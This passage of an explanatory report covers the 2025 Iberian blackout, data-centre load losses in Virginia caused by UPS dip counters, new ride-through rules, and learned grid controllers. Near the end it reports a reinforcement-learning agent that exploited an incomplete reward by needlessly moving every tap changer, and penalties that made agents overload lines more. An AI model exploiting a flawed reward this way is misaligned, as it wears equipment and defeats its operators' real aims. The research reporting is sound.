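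Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reposted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal was too short to count.

### The argument over blame

Red Eléctrica and the Spanish government each published a report in June 2025. Red Eléctrica said that some of the conventional plants it had engaged to control voltage had underperformed. The panel's factual report of October 2025 broadly agreed with the government's account of events, according to Pilar Sanchez Molina in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*.

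The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. In June 2026 Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, said that the company had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had not acted on repeated warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). EPRI's review supports part of this. One generator was reported unavailable the night before, nobody replaced it, and the number of plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025.

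These accusations are compatible. Red Eléctrica chose how many plants to rely on, and some of those plants then did less than it expected. Because it had scheduled few plants, each shortfall was more serious.

CNMC, which now decides who broke the rules, had itself confirmed that Spain could operate at up to 435 kV. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had already asked for a rule requiring renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for regulatory approval. In April 2026, CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Its first proposed penalties, which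 Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December, are for minor infringements, with a ceiling of €600,000.

The public argument has mostly been about renewable energy and Spain's plan to close its nuclear plants. Pedro Fresco, head of the energy-industry association AVAESEN, argues in *Un año después del apagón, sí sabemos sus causas* (2026) that renewables did not cause the blackout. ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, also said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026).

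That is right about the technology, since inverters can control voltage when the rules require it, but it slightly understates the problems with how Spain expanded wind and solar power. Wind and solar plants displaced generators that responded to voltage, and for years Spain let the new plants connect without requiring them to do the same.

In simulations, the panel found that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, although many commentators also blamed a lack of it for the blackout. Inertia slows a change in frequency but does not absorb reactive power. The large rotating generators that supply inertia usually control voltage too, so more of them in the south-west might well have helped for that reason.

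The panel concluded that no single cause was enough to produce the blackout. It blamed several interacting factors, with ineffective voltage control in Spain at the centre. The mechanism supports this conclusion, even if it could sound like a way for grid operators and regulators to avoid blaming one another. The oscillation measures would have been harmless without the fixed power factors and idle reactors, and the badly set relays would not have tripped if voltage had not risen.

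### Hidden settings and slow hands

One could conclude from all this that automatic equipment had too much power, or that it had too little. Both conclusions are partly right.

The argument that the automation was at fault starts with a transformer at Granada, which tripped while its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The relay was responding to voltage on the 220 kV side, where the plants connect. A transformer normally corrects its ratio by changing taps, which takes time, and EPRI found that voltage on the 400 kV network had in places climbed by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. Voltage on the 220 kV side could therefore be too high while the 400 kV side was still within limits. The operators' N-1 calculations had shown a secure grid all morning, but they would not have revealed a relay threshold at someone else's substation.

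Albustami and Taha propose a program that estimates the voltage at each relay after a possible event, compares it with that relay's setting and predicts which plants would trip next. In simulations on a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time a relay takes to act. If a setting is missing, the program can only use a range of values or report the outcome as undetermined. A grid operator would still need plant owners to disclose their settings, and some Spanish owners could not explain why their plants had disconnected.

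The case for more automation rests on the shunt reactors, which lower the grid's voltage when connected. Over 40% of their capacity sat unused while voltage rose out of control. Designers had automated the protection of individual plants but left the protection of the grid's voltage largely to people. Relays could disconnect a plant in a fraction of a second, while operators needed minutes to choose a reactor and connect it. No amount of training or better displays would have made the operators fast enough.

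The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends automatic reactor switching. Cortinas called such control "something we've been able to do for decades". It is simple to follow, since it needs only a voltage threshold and a delay. The delay would have to be set carefully, because voltage dipped and recovered repeatedly during the oscillations, and a controller with too short a delay might have switched reactors in and out each time. If Spain installs hundreds of these devices, everyone who depends on them will also need to know their settings, or the devices will add to the first problem.

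### What had changed by late 2026

The most visible reform lets renewable plants follow voltage targets that Red Eléctrica sends in real time, instead of keeping a fixed power factor. It began on 17 March 2026, three days before the final report, and each plant must first pass technical tests. By 30 October, 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts (GW) had qualified, according to Sandra Acosta in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (2026), and CNMC had counted a gain of 5 GW in three months. The 15 GW is the capacity Red Eléctrica can call on, since not all qualified plants provide the service continuously.

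Until more plants qualify, Red Eléctrica is relying on gas-fired plants to hold the voltage steady. It scheduled more of them after the blackout, a policy that had cost wind and solar companies €120 million by September 2026, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026). Acosta reports that CNMC has since seen this use of gas plants decline.

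Progress on the other recommendations is harder to establish. The panel wants Spain to keep its 400 kV grid below 420 kV, automate its shunt reactors and check the relay settings of its generators. It also wants small solar inverters to stay connected when voltage is high, and load-shedding schemes to account for voltage as well as frequency. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to follow up.

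Operators also had trouble restarting the grid, which they do piece by piece from power stations that can start without outside electricity. These attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and power had to come from neighbouring areas. The panel recommends realistic tests every three years. In a report of 30 September 2026, CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure, as José A. González reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026). Some stations in the restart plan were unavailable on the day, and CNMC asked Red Eléctrica to ensure that their planned outages do not coincide.

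## Data centres that disconnect themselves from the grid

Large customers also have protective settings, and they can disconnect together just as power plants do. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a short circuit on a single power line there led dozens of them to switch to backup power, and the grid suddenly lost 1,500 MW or more of demand. None of these events caused a blackout. The controls that disconnected the data centres used fixed rules rather than AI. The one that mattered most in 2024 simply counted voltage disturbances and switched to backup power at the third.

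### How a data centre's backup supply works

Computers fail if their power stops for even a fraction of a second, so a data centre has uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) that take over as soon as grid voltage goes out of range. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025) describes the main designs. Some sites have central units that each support 2 to 5 MW from a bank of batteries, and others have many 3 to 4 kW units in the server racks. The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to start a backup generator.

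When grid voltage recovers, a battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid automatically. In conference slides published by NERC (2026), one manufacturer describes a unit that waits for one second of stable voltage and then returns the load over ten seconds. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel instead of batteries to keep a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Staff usually have to switch its load back by hand.

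Some data centres also have a control that counts voltage dips. After a set number of dips, typically three within one minute, the control moves the load to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. Wind turbines in South Australia had a similar limit in 2016, which also surprised the grid operator.

### Why a power line reconnects itself

Most short circuits on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning, for example, can start an arc through the air, which goes out once relays disconnect the line. Utilities therefore set the circuit breakers to close again automatically, often within a second. If the fault has gone, the line stays in service. If it has not, the relays trip the line again, and the breakers may close again after longer waits. After the last attempt they lock open, and a crew has to find the damage.

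Each attempt to reconnect a line with a lasting fault repeats the short circuit. Voltage drops across the surrounding area until the relays and breakers disconnect the line again, a few hundredths of a second later. A lasting fault therefore produces a series of voltage dips at intervals that an engineer chose in advance.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line owned by the utility Dominion Energy, causing a permanent fault. The breakers at each end of the line tried three times to reclose. Both ends closed together on the first attempt and about five seconds apart on the next two, so the grid's voltage dipped six times, including the dip from the initial fault. NERC recorded the time of each dip to the millisecond.

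| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A recloses again |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B recloses again |

During the six dips, which together lasted about a third of a second, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40% of normal. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. According to Bauer's NERC presentation *Data Center Event* (2025), it came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW.

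The grid's operators saw a large block of demand disappear even though no utility breaker had disconnected the data centres. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring it down.

The investigators were puzzled at first because load on battery UPS should have come back within seconds. The data centres' owners told them about the counters, and Bauer's slides mention a call with the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in which the practice came up.

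All the equipment worked as intended. The relays cleared every fault in less than 70 milliseconds, and the breakers followed their programmed sequence. The UPS units kept the computers running until the counters switched the computers to backup power. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between reclosing and counting. With this reclosing sequence, any lasting fault would cause three dips within 16 seconds, and a typical counter would act on the third. An engineer who had both settings could have predicted the result. STPA could also have found the problem, but only if the analysts had included the utility's breakers and its customers' counters in the same diagram.

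### What a longer delay would have changed

A counter set to three dips in one minute acts when

t(n+2) − t(n) ≤ 60 seconds

where t(n) is the time of dip n. On 10 July the first three dips took only 15.9 seconds. Suppose Dominion had made the breakers wait 45 seconds longer before their second attempt and had left the other delays alone. The dips would then have come at 0, 0.5, 60.9, 66.3, 121.2 and 126.7 seconds. Any three dips in a row would have taken at least 60.4 seconds, so the counter would never have reached three. Most of the 1,260 MW would probably have returned to the grid after each dip. Since the margin is less than half a second, a careful engineer would choose a still longer delay.

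Leaving out the immediate attempt would have helped much less. The first three dips would have come at 0, 15.9 and 21.3 seconds, and the counters would have acted about five seconds later than they did. It would have worked only if end B had also waited to see whether the line stayed in service after end A closed, which would have put the dips at 0, 15.9 and 76.2 seconds.

With a longer delay, a line that could have returned on the second attempt stays out for another 45 seconds. The grid should be able to withstand that under the N-1 rule, but it has less margin if something else fails in the meantime. The delay also works only for counters with the typical settings, so a site that allowed three dips in two minutes would still have disconnected.

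Changing the counters is therefore more dependable. In *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, Rashwan and Meridji (2026) advise owners to omit or disable such counters. Owners who keep one can set it to tolerate several reclosing attempts, if the company that runs the line agrees.

### The larger loss of July 2026

The next large loss of load in Virginia came on 17 February 2025, after a tree struck a 230 kV line. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, put the loss at about 1,500 MW in *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. Dominion put it at 1,800 MW, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), and NERC's chief engineer used the same number.

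A much larger loss followed at 07:56 on 22 July 2026. A conductor on another Dominion line pulled out of the sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | The two ends reclose in turn and trip again |
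| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The two ends make their last attempts and lock open |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |

PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, its largest such loss ever. This is less than the sum of the two drops, perhaps because some load had returned between them. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM's area control error rose to 3,928 MW. PJM cut generation and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. Meanwhile, one nearby generator absorbed 266 Mvar to hold voltage down, automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitors, and Dominion connected two reactors. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

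According to PJM, the first loss, of nearly 3,000 MW, caused the second by raising the voltage, which made more data centres switch to backup power. Power plants that disconnected in Spain the year before had raised the voltage at neighbouring plants in much the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the timing leaves some doubt. The second loss came ten seconds after the last reclosing attempt, so the final voltage dips may have contributed. PJM's load readings also show a drop of almost 3,800 MW by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before the second loss in Dominion's timeline.

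The later reclosing attempts came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, the same intervals as in 2024. In January 2025, NERC had advised utilities to consider voltage-sensitive loads when setting these delays, but this line evidently still used the old sequence.

Wharton says only that the transfer was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance", and according to Dominion's slides, load left during the reclosing events. Neither company has named a counter, and PJM's account of 16 November gives no more specific cause. The counters may have disconnected the data centres again, but the depth of a single dip or something else could also have done so.

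Local high voltage is a more immediate danger than a frequency rise of less than 0.1 Hz, which is not alarming on a network as large as the one covering eastern North America. Northern Virginia's two main clusters of data centres have drawn up to about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, though not necessarily at the same time, so a similar fault could remove considerably more load than this one did.

### Why the data centres chose these settings

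The Data Center Coalition told NERC that its members' designs follow the ITIC curve, a computer-industry guideline for the voltages that equipment should tolerate. Under the curve, equipment should survive a complete loss of voltage for up to 20 milliseconds, or a drop to 70% of normal for up to half a second. In the July 2024 dips, voltage fell far below 70% of normal and the dips lasted at least 42 milliseconds, so switching to the UPS units each time was justified under the curve. The group also stressed cooling, which is critical after a disturbance because servers overheat without it.

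The counter probably has a similar purpose. Three dips in a minute suggest a continuing problem on the grid, so it is prudent to start the generators before the batteries run down. Requiring a person to switch back also gives staff time to check that the problem is over.

These choices are reasonable for one building, because its owner loses a lot of money if the servers fail and bears almost none of the cost of disturbing the grid. They cause trouble when dozens of neighbouring sites do the same. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres were "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like" and compared them with early wind and solar plants, whose inverters also disconnected too readily.

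Software can fix at least part of the problem. The manufacturer in the NERC slides describes a new mode in which the UPS stays connected as much as possible and restores the load quickly after a short interruption.

### Rules for computational loads

NERC's compulsory standards have not applied to data centres, which regulators treated as ordinary customers. In September 2025 NERC warned the industry about several unexpected losses of more than 1,000 MW of demand, most of them in 2024 or 2025. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert about "computational loads", which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

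The draft in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting the settings that switch a site to backup power, studying each year how much load a fault could remove, and installing fault recorders. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions. The draft also calls for tests before a new site goes into service, including a voltage change of at least 10% where possible, but a single shallow change would not reveal a counter that switches the site to backup after repeated voltage dips.

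On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of compulsory standards by 31 December. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes three drafts: CLO-001 on connection requirements, studies and modelling data, CLO-002 on communication with control rooms, and CLO-003 on protection settings and recording equipment. The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October and apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In April NERC had proposed a lower threshold of 20 MW and 60 kV. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

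The first standards do not set minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to add in 2027. Until then, a data centre could disclose its counter, comply with every national standard and still disconnect from the grid at the third voltage dip. FERC also wants a plan for further standards by 31 March 2027 (Henry, 2026, *Large Load Risk*).

PJM has moved faster, asking FERC on 16 November to approve ride-through rules that would take effect on 16 January 2027 (*PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, PJM Inside Lines, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year to do so. PJM already serves about 10 GW of computational load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

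PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) contains the detailed limits. A site must stay connected for at least 0.25 seconds when voltage is below half of normal, nearly four times as long as the longest dip in July 2024. It may draw less power during the dip but must return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of voltage recovering. A UPS that takes ten seconds to return the load would fail, so some sites without counters would also need changes.

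The draft also forbids a site from switching to backup power solely because of the number of voltage dips. If its equipment cannot work without a dip counter, the site must stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July 2024 sequence, with six dips in 82 seconds, falls just within that requirement.

Other rules differ. Dominion requires large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts, while American Electric Power requires them to ride through only two consecutive voltage excursions (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). A counter that disconnects a data centre on the third dip would satisfy American Electric Power's rule. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, exempts many sites that were operating or had approval by 14 November 2025. PJM's decision to include existing sites seems right, because existing sites caused all three losses in Virginia.

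### How AI training makes demand oscillate

Data centres can also disturb a grid while they stay connected. Training a large AI model usually uses thousands of chips. They all calculate for a moment, then exchange results and wait for one another, drawing less power while they wait. Because the chips work in step, the whole site's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts at regular intervals.

This is most dangerous when the rhythm matches one of the grid's natural oscillations, such as the swing between Iberia and eastern Europe that takes about five seconds. In a simple model of an oscillator, a push at its natural frequency produces a swing about

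1 / (2 × damping ratio)

times as large as the response to a slow push of the same strength. At a damping ratio of 5%, the swing is ten times as large. Faster rhythms can also twist the shafts of turbines in nearby power plants.

Slides from CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of grid engineers, list data-centre oscillations in both Dominion's and ERCOT's territory. Rashwan and Meridji advise grid operators to prohibit data centres from driving oscillations on the grid and to encourage them to smooth their demand on site. Owners can do this with batteries or by keeping the chips busy while they wait. Where some oscillation remains, grid operators can ban it at the most dangerous frequencies. They will have to update the list of banned frequencies as new lines and power plants change the grid's natural frequencies.

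## Controllers that learn from data

The automatic equipment in the cases from Three Mile Island to the Virginia data centres ran on fixed logic. A learned controller usually contains a neural network, which is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs score well. Engineers choose the data and the scoring method, but nobody writes the resulting rule, and reading the weights does not reveal it.

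Grid companies use such networks mainly to make forecasts and give advice. In Switzerland, a program with learned parts has ordered reserve power without human approval since 2025.

### Learning to predict and learning to act

Most networks in the power industry learn from examples with known answers, a method called supervised learning. To forecast demand, for instance, engineers collect past weather data along with the demand that followed. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error over n examples:

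error = (1/n) × Σ (prediction − true value)²

A network can also learn to imitate a slow calculation. Engineers run the ordinary program on many thousands of grid conditions, then train the network to reproduce its answers much faster. Contingency analysis is a good candidate because it repeats a similar calculation for every line or generator that might fail. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains that one of ERCOT's security programs is so slow that ERCOT has to limit what it studies in real time. The review suggests that machine learning could allow a wider range of studies.

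The network is fast, but it makes errors. A grid operator that checks 800 possible failures every five minutes makes 230,400 checks a day, so a network that is right 99.9% of the time is still wrong about 230 times. The ordinary program can clear a harmless failure that the network flags, but nobody rechecks a dangerous one that it passes. A careful grid operator would therefore set the network to raise many false alarms, although checking them uses up some of the time the network saves.

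Forecasts can also be accurate on average but miss important changes. *From solar generation to balancing* (2025), from the Swiss research centre CSEM, describes the centre's model for forecasting the mismatch between electricity supply and demand in Switzerland. The model reduced the error for the next time step by 25% but predicted only 33% of the switches between surplus and shortage.

Supervised learning needs correct answers to copy. For many control problems nobody knows the correct answer, so researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error. An engineer has to define three things:

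- The state is the information the agent receives, such as the flow on each line.
- The actions are the changes it can make, such as opening a switch.
- The reward is a number that scores the result of each action.

Training favours actions that lead to a high total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, a reward about eight hours away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent tries many bad actions while it learns, so researchers normally train it in a simulator.

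### Rerouting power at a substation

Researchers have tested reinforcement learning most thoroughly on rerouting power by changing connections inside substations. Many substations have two busbars, thick conductors to which staff can connect lines, generators and customers. A switch called a coupler normally joins the busbars. Opening it splits the substation into two separate points, which changes the flows on the lines.

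Suppose two lines run from a power station to a town whose three districts use 40, 70 and 90 MW. Line 2 has twice the reactance of line 1, meaning it opposes alternating current twice as strongly, so it carries half as much power when the busbars are joined. Line 1 then carries 133 MW, above its limit of 120 MW, and line 2 carries 67 MW, below its limit of 100 MW. If the operator splits the busbars, each line carries only what the districts on its own busbar use.

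| Arrangement | Line 1 (limit 120 MW) | Line 2 (limit 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Busbars joined | 133 | 67 |
| 90 MW district on line 1, the others on line 2 | 90 | 110 |
| 40 and 70 MW districts on line 1, the other on line 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 40 and 90 MW districts on line 1, the other on line 2 | 130 | 70 |

Putting only the 90 MW district on line 1 relieves that line but overloads line 2. Only one of the eight ways to divide the three districts between the lines keeps both lines within their limits.

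The right arrangement also changes during the day. Suppose that by evening the largest district uses 105 MW and the smallest uses 25 MW. The town still uses 200 MW in total, but the afternoon arrangement would now overload line 2 with 105 MW. The only arrangement that works is the reverse, with the largest district on line 1 and the other two on line 2.

Splitting a substation also has a drawback. If one line fails while the busbars are apart, the districts it supplies lose power at once. If the busbars were joined, the other line would still supply the whole town for a short time, though it would be badly overloaded.

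Real substations offer far more choices. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) counts 55 possible arrangements for a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 for some larger ones. Switching between arrangements costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. Even so, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes grid operators' use of switching as "minimal".

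### How well agents run a simulated grid

In 2019 the French grid company RTE began a series of competitions on this task, called Learning to Run a Power Network. The 2020 round attracted more than 300 participants (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*). Each entry ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. It had complete information about the grid and could simulate an action before taking it. It could rearrange substations, switch lines or change the output of generators. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected, and the run ended as soon as any customer lost power.

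The competition had two tracks. In one, an opposing program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other tested entries on mixes of renewable and conventional generation that were not in their training data.

The organisers scored each week on a scale with four fixed points:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | −100 |
| Survived as long as a program that does nothing | 0 |
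| Survived the whole week | 80 |
| Survived and also cut operating costs by a further 20% | 100 |

The final score was the average over 24 weeks. A team from the technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.3 points against the opponent and 51.1 on the unfamiliar mixes. A simple program that used no reinforcement learning came second on the unfamiliar mixes, with 49.3 points. It worked through a list of 200 switching actions, testing them in simulation. None of the best entries survived all 24 weeks on either track.

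The Huawei team, which came second against the opponent, first built a program that searched a shortlist of about 200 actions and scored 40 to 45. A network trained to imitate that program scored about 40. Reinforcement learning, starting from that network, then raised the score to nearly 50. Marot and colleagues also report that every leading agent based on reinforcement learning checked its proposed actions in the simulator before choosing one.

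Better rules later brought a rule-based program to about the level of the learned agent. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) added two rules to Huawei's rule-based program. One preferred actions that would leave the grid stable even if another line failed, and the other returned substations to their original arrangement when the danger had passed. The program's performance rose by up to 27%, although the learned agent needed less computing. In the 2021 competition, a rule-based entry again came second, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025).

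Larger grids are much harder. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of French, British and German grid operators, built the RL2Grid benchmark on RTE's simulator. They tested three standard learning algorithms over a simulated month, each with the 50 most promising switching actions. They also tested versions with a written rule, such as doing nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity.

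| Simulated grid | Best agent without a rule: share of month survived | Best agent with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, with random line failures | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, with random line failures and batteries | 7% | 28% |

Even with a rule, the best agents kept the larger grids running for only six to nine days on average. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and used common algorithms, so these figures are a baseline, not the best achievable.

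Agents that use tree search do better than those that don't, at least on a small grid. Such an agent simulates an action and the possible actions after it, then follows the branch that keeps the grid running longest. One of these agents won the 2022 competition. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang tested similar agents on the 14-substation grid for four simulated weeks in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Their best agent survived 98.43% of the time on average, compared with 91.80% for the best agent without tree search and 10.5% for doing nothing.

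Search may have contributed more to this result than learning did. In a comparison of search methods, a version with learned guidance lasted 7,250 of the 8,064 steps, while one without it lasted 7,220. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and that written rules and search may account for much of the apparent skill.

An average survival rate also makes an agent look safer than it is. If three runs in every hundred ended in a blackout halfway through, the average would still be 98.5%. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent that got through 965 of 1,000 simulated weeks on a 14-substation grid. This is impressive for a simple method, but the same failure rate on a real grid would mean almost two blackouts a year.

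The simulator is also simpler than a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues note that real networks have hundreds or thousands of connection points, and that real substations cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar. The simulator uses artificial demand data and does not check every possible single failure, although the N-1 rule requires this. It calculates the grid's condition only once every five minutes, so it leaves out what relays and inverters do within fractions of a second. An agent trained this way could not learn about a hidden setting like the dip counter in South Australia's wind turbines, because the simulator does not include one.

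### What grid companies have put into use

The Optimizer Autopilot at Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid operator, is the clearest example of a system with learned parts that acts on its own. When supply and demand differ, Swissgrid pays power stations to raise or lower their output. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the program monitors the balance, forecasts how much of this reserve the grid will need, and activates it in the cheapest market. It normally uses slower reserve first and saves the fast automatic type for critical situations. A Swissgrid job advertisement mentions machine-learning models and optimisation, so the machine-learning models probably make the forecast while more conventional software chooses the offers.

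The program began as an advisory tool. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how the company then made it fully automatic between January and May 2025, though operators still check its results regularly. Steiner is a communications manager at Swissgrid, and the reported savings and better forecasts are the company's own claims. But the history is plausible, and it suggests that a company can end up automating a decision because its operators are too busy to use a program's advice.

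Researchers in China developed a reinforcement-learning agent to control voltage and reduce losses in Jiangsu province's grid. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, they installed a prototype in the provincial grid company's control centre, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and could calculate an action in less than 20 milliseconds. The researchers tested these actions numerically on snapshots of the real grid. The results support using the agent as an adviser, but do not show how it would perform if it controlled equipment directly.

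Another Chinese system, DeepThermal, uses reinforcement learning to tune combustion in coal-fired power stations. Trial and error on a working boiler would be dangerous, so the system's developers trained DeepThermal on the plants' past operating data and on a simulator learned from that data. They reported installing it at four large plants and improving combustion efficiency.

European grid operators mostly use congestion software for advice. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, built GridOptions, which recommends substation arrangements for the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that simple arrangements often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. The first version covered only nine substations and used search rather than a learned model. It took about an hour to run, and its developers suggested machine learning as a way to shorten that time.

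GridOptions could have produced new arrangements every day, but operators would have had to study each one before they could trust it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update about once a month after discussing the changes with them. The shortlist gave up some of the possible benefit but let operators get to know the arrangements before using them. By 2026, TenneT's measures against congestion also included topology optimisation led by machine learning, according to IT Brief UK.

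A benchmarking report by the British grid operator NESO found that a handful of grid operators were at an early stage of using machine learning to choose network arrangements. The tools it reviewed were not connected to the systems that control the grid. In Germany, the research project *InnOpTEM* tried reinforcement learning to manage congestion, and its results serve mainly to support operators' decisions.

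ERCOT uses its learned models only to inform its staff. One forecasts how much energy the batteries in Texas hold, and another forecasts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption. Both forecasts cover up to a week ahead and are updated every hour. ERCOT says the industry has been slow to adopt machine learning for other work, partly because engineers find it hard to explain a model's results.

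### How learned controllers fail

Almost all the evidence about how learned grid controllers fail comes from simulation, partly because few are in service. The lack of real accidents is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe.

A learned controller may fail in conditions outside its training data. In one track of the 2020 competition, agents trained on grids with 10 to 30% renewable energy. The best agents failed to complete seven of the 24 test weeks, and all seven weeks had renewable shares of about 27 or 32%. The 32% weeks were slightly outside the training range, and Marot and colleagues thought the agents had trouble extrapolating. But agents also failed at 27%, within the range, so grids with more renewable energy may simply have been harder to run.

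Other simulations gave better results. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, worked with the grid operator for New England. They trained agents on grid models with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of the lines, and the agents still controlled voltage well on the correct model. Another agent was tested on a model of the New England grid with ten combinations of line failures that were not in its training. It corrected the voltage in a single step in all 5,000 tests.

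This is encouraging, but the 5,000 tests covered only ten combinations. Even if they had been a random sample, success on all ten would be compatible with failure on as many as a quarter of the others. Voltage control may also be easier to learn than substation switching, because many small adjustments can correct the same problem.

Rare emergencies are difficult for an agent because it gets little practice with them. If an emergency occurs once in ten years, it accounts for about one in a million five-minute steps, so the operating records used to train an agent might not include one. Engineers can simulate emergencies, but only those they think of. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that agents in RTE's simulator had trouble adapting when lines disconnected. Marot and colleagues found that training against an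 opponent that disconnects lines makes agents more robust. The agents still failed most often in simulated winter weeks, when demand was high and the lines had less spare capacity.

The reward can also omit something that matters. Shi and colleagues trained an agent to keep voltage within limits on a simulated 200-node grid by moving tap changers, which adjust the voltage ratio of transformers. Each movement causes wear, but their first reward included no penalty for it, and the agent moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests. When the researchers added a bonus for every device left alone, the agent made fewer adjustments. The original agent had worked as instructed, but the instruction was incomplete. The S Line scheme in California also followed an incomplete instruction in 2011, but an engineer could read that instruction and see what it would do.

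Adding constraints or goals to the reward can make an agent perform worse. Marchesini and colleagues explicitly penalized agents for overloading lines during training, and these agents overloaded lines more than agents trained without the penalties. The researchers suggest that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. Similarly, Zetto and colleagues found that their tree-search agent lasted 7,937 steps with a reward that depended only on survival, but 4,484 with a reward that combined several goals. The test measured only survival, which favored the simpler reward, but a grid operator must also consider cost and wear. Fixed limits outside the neural network can handle some of these concerns.

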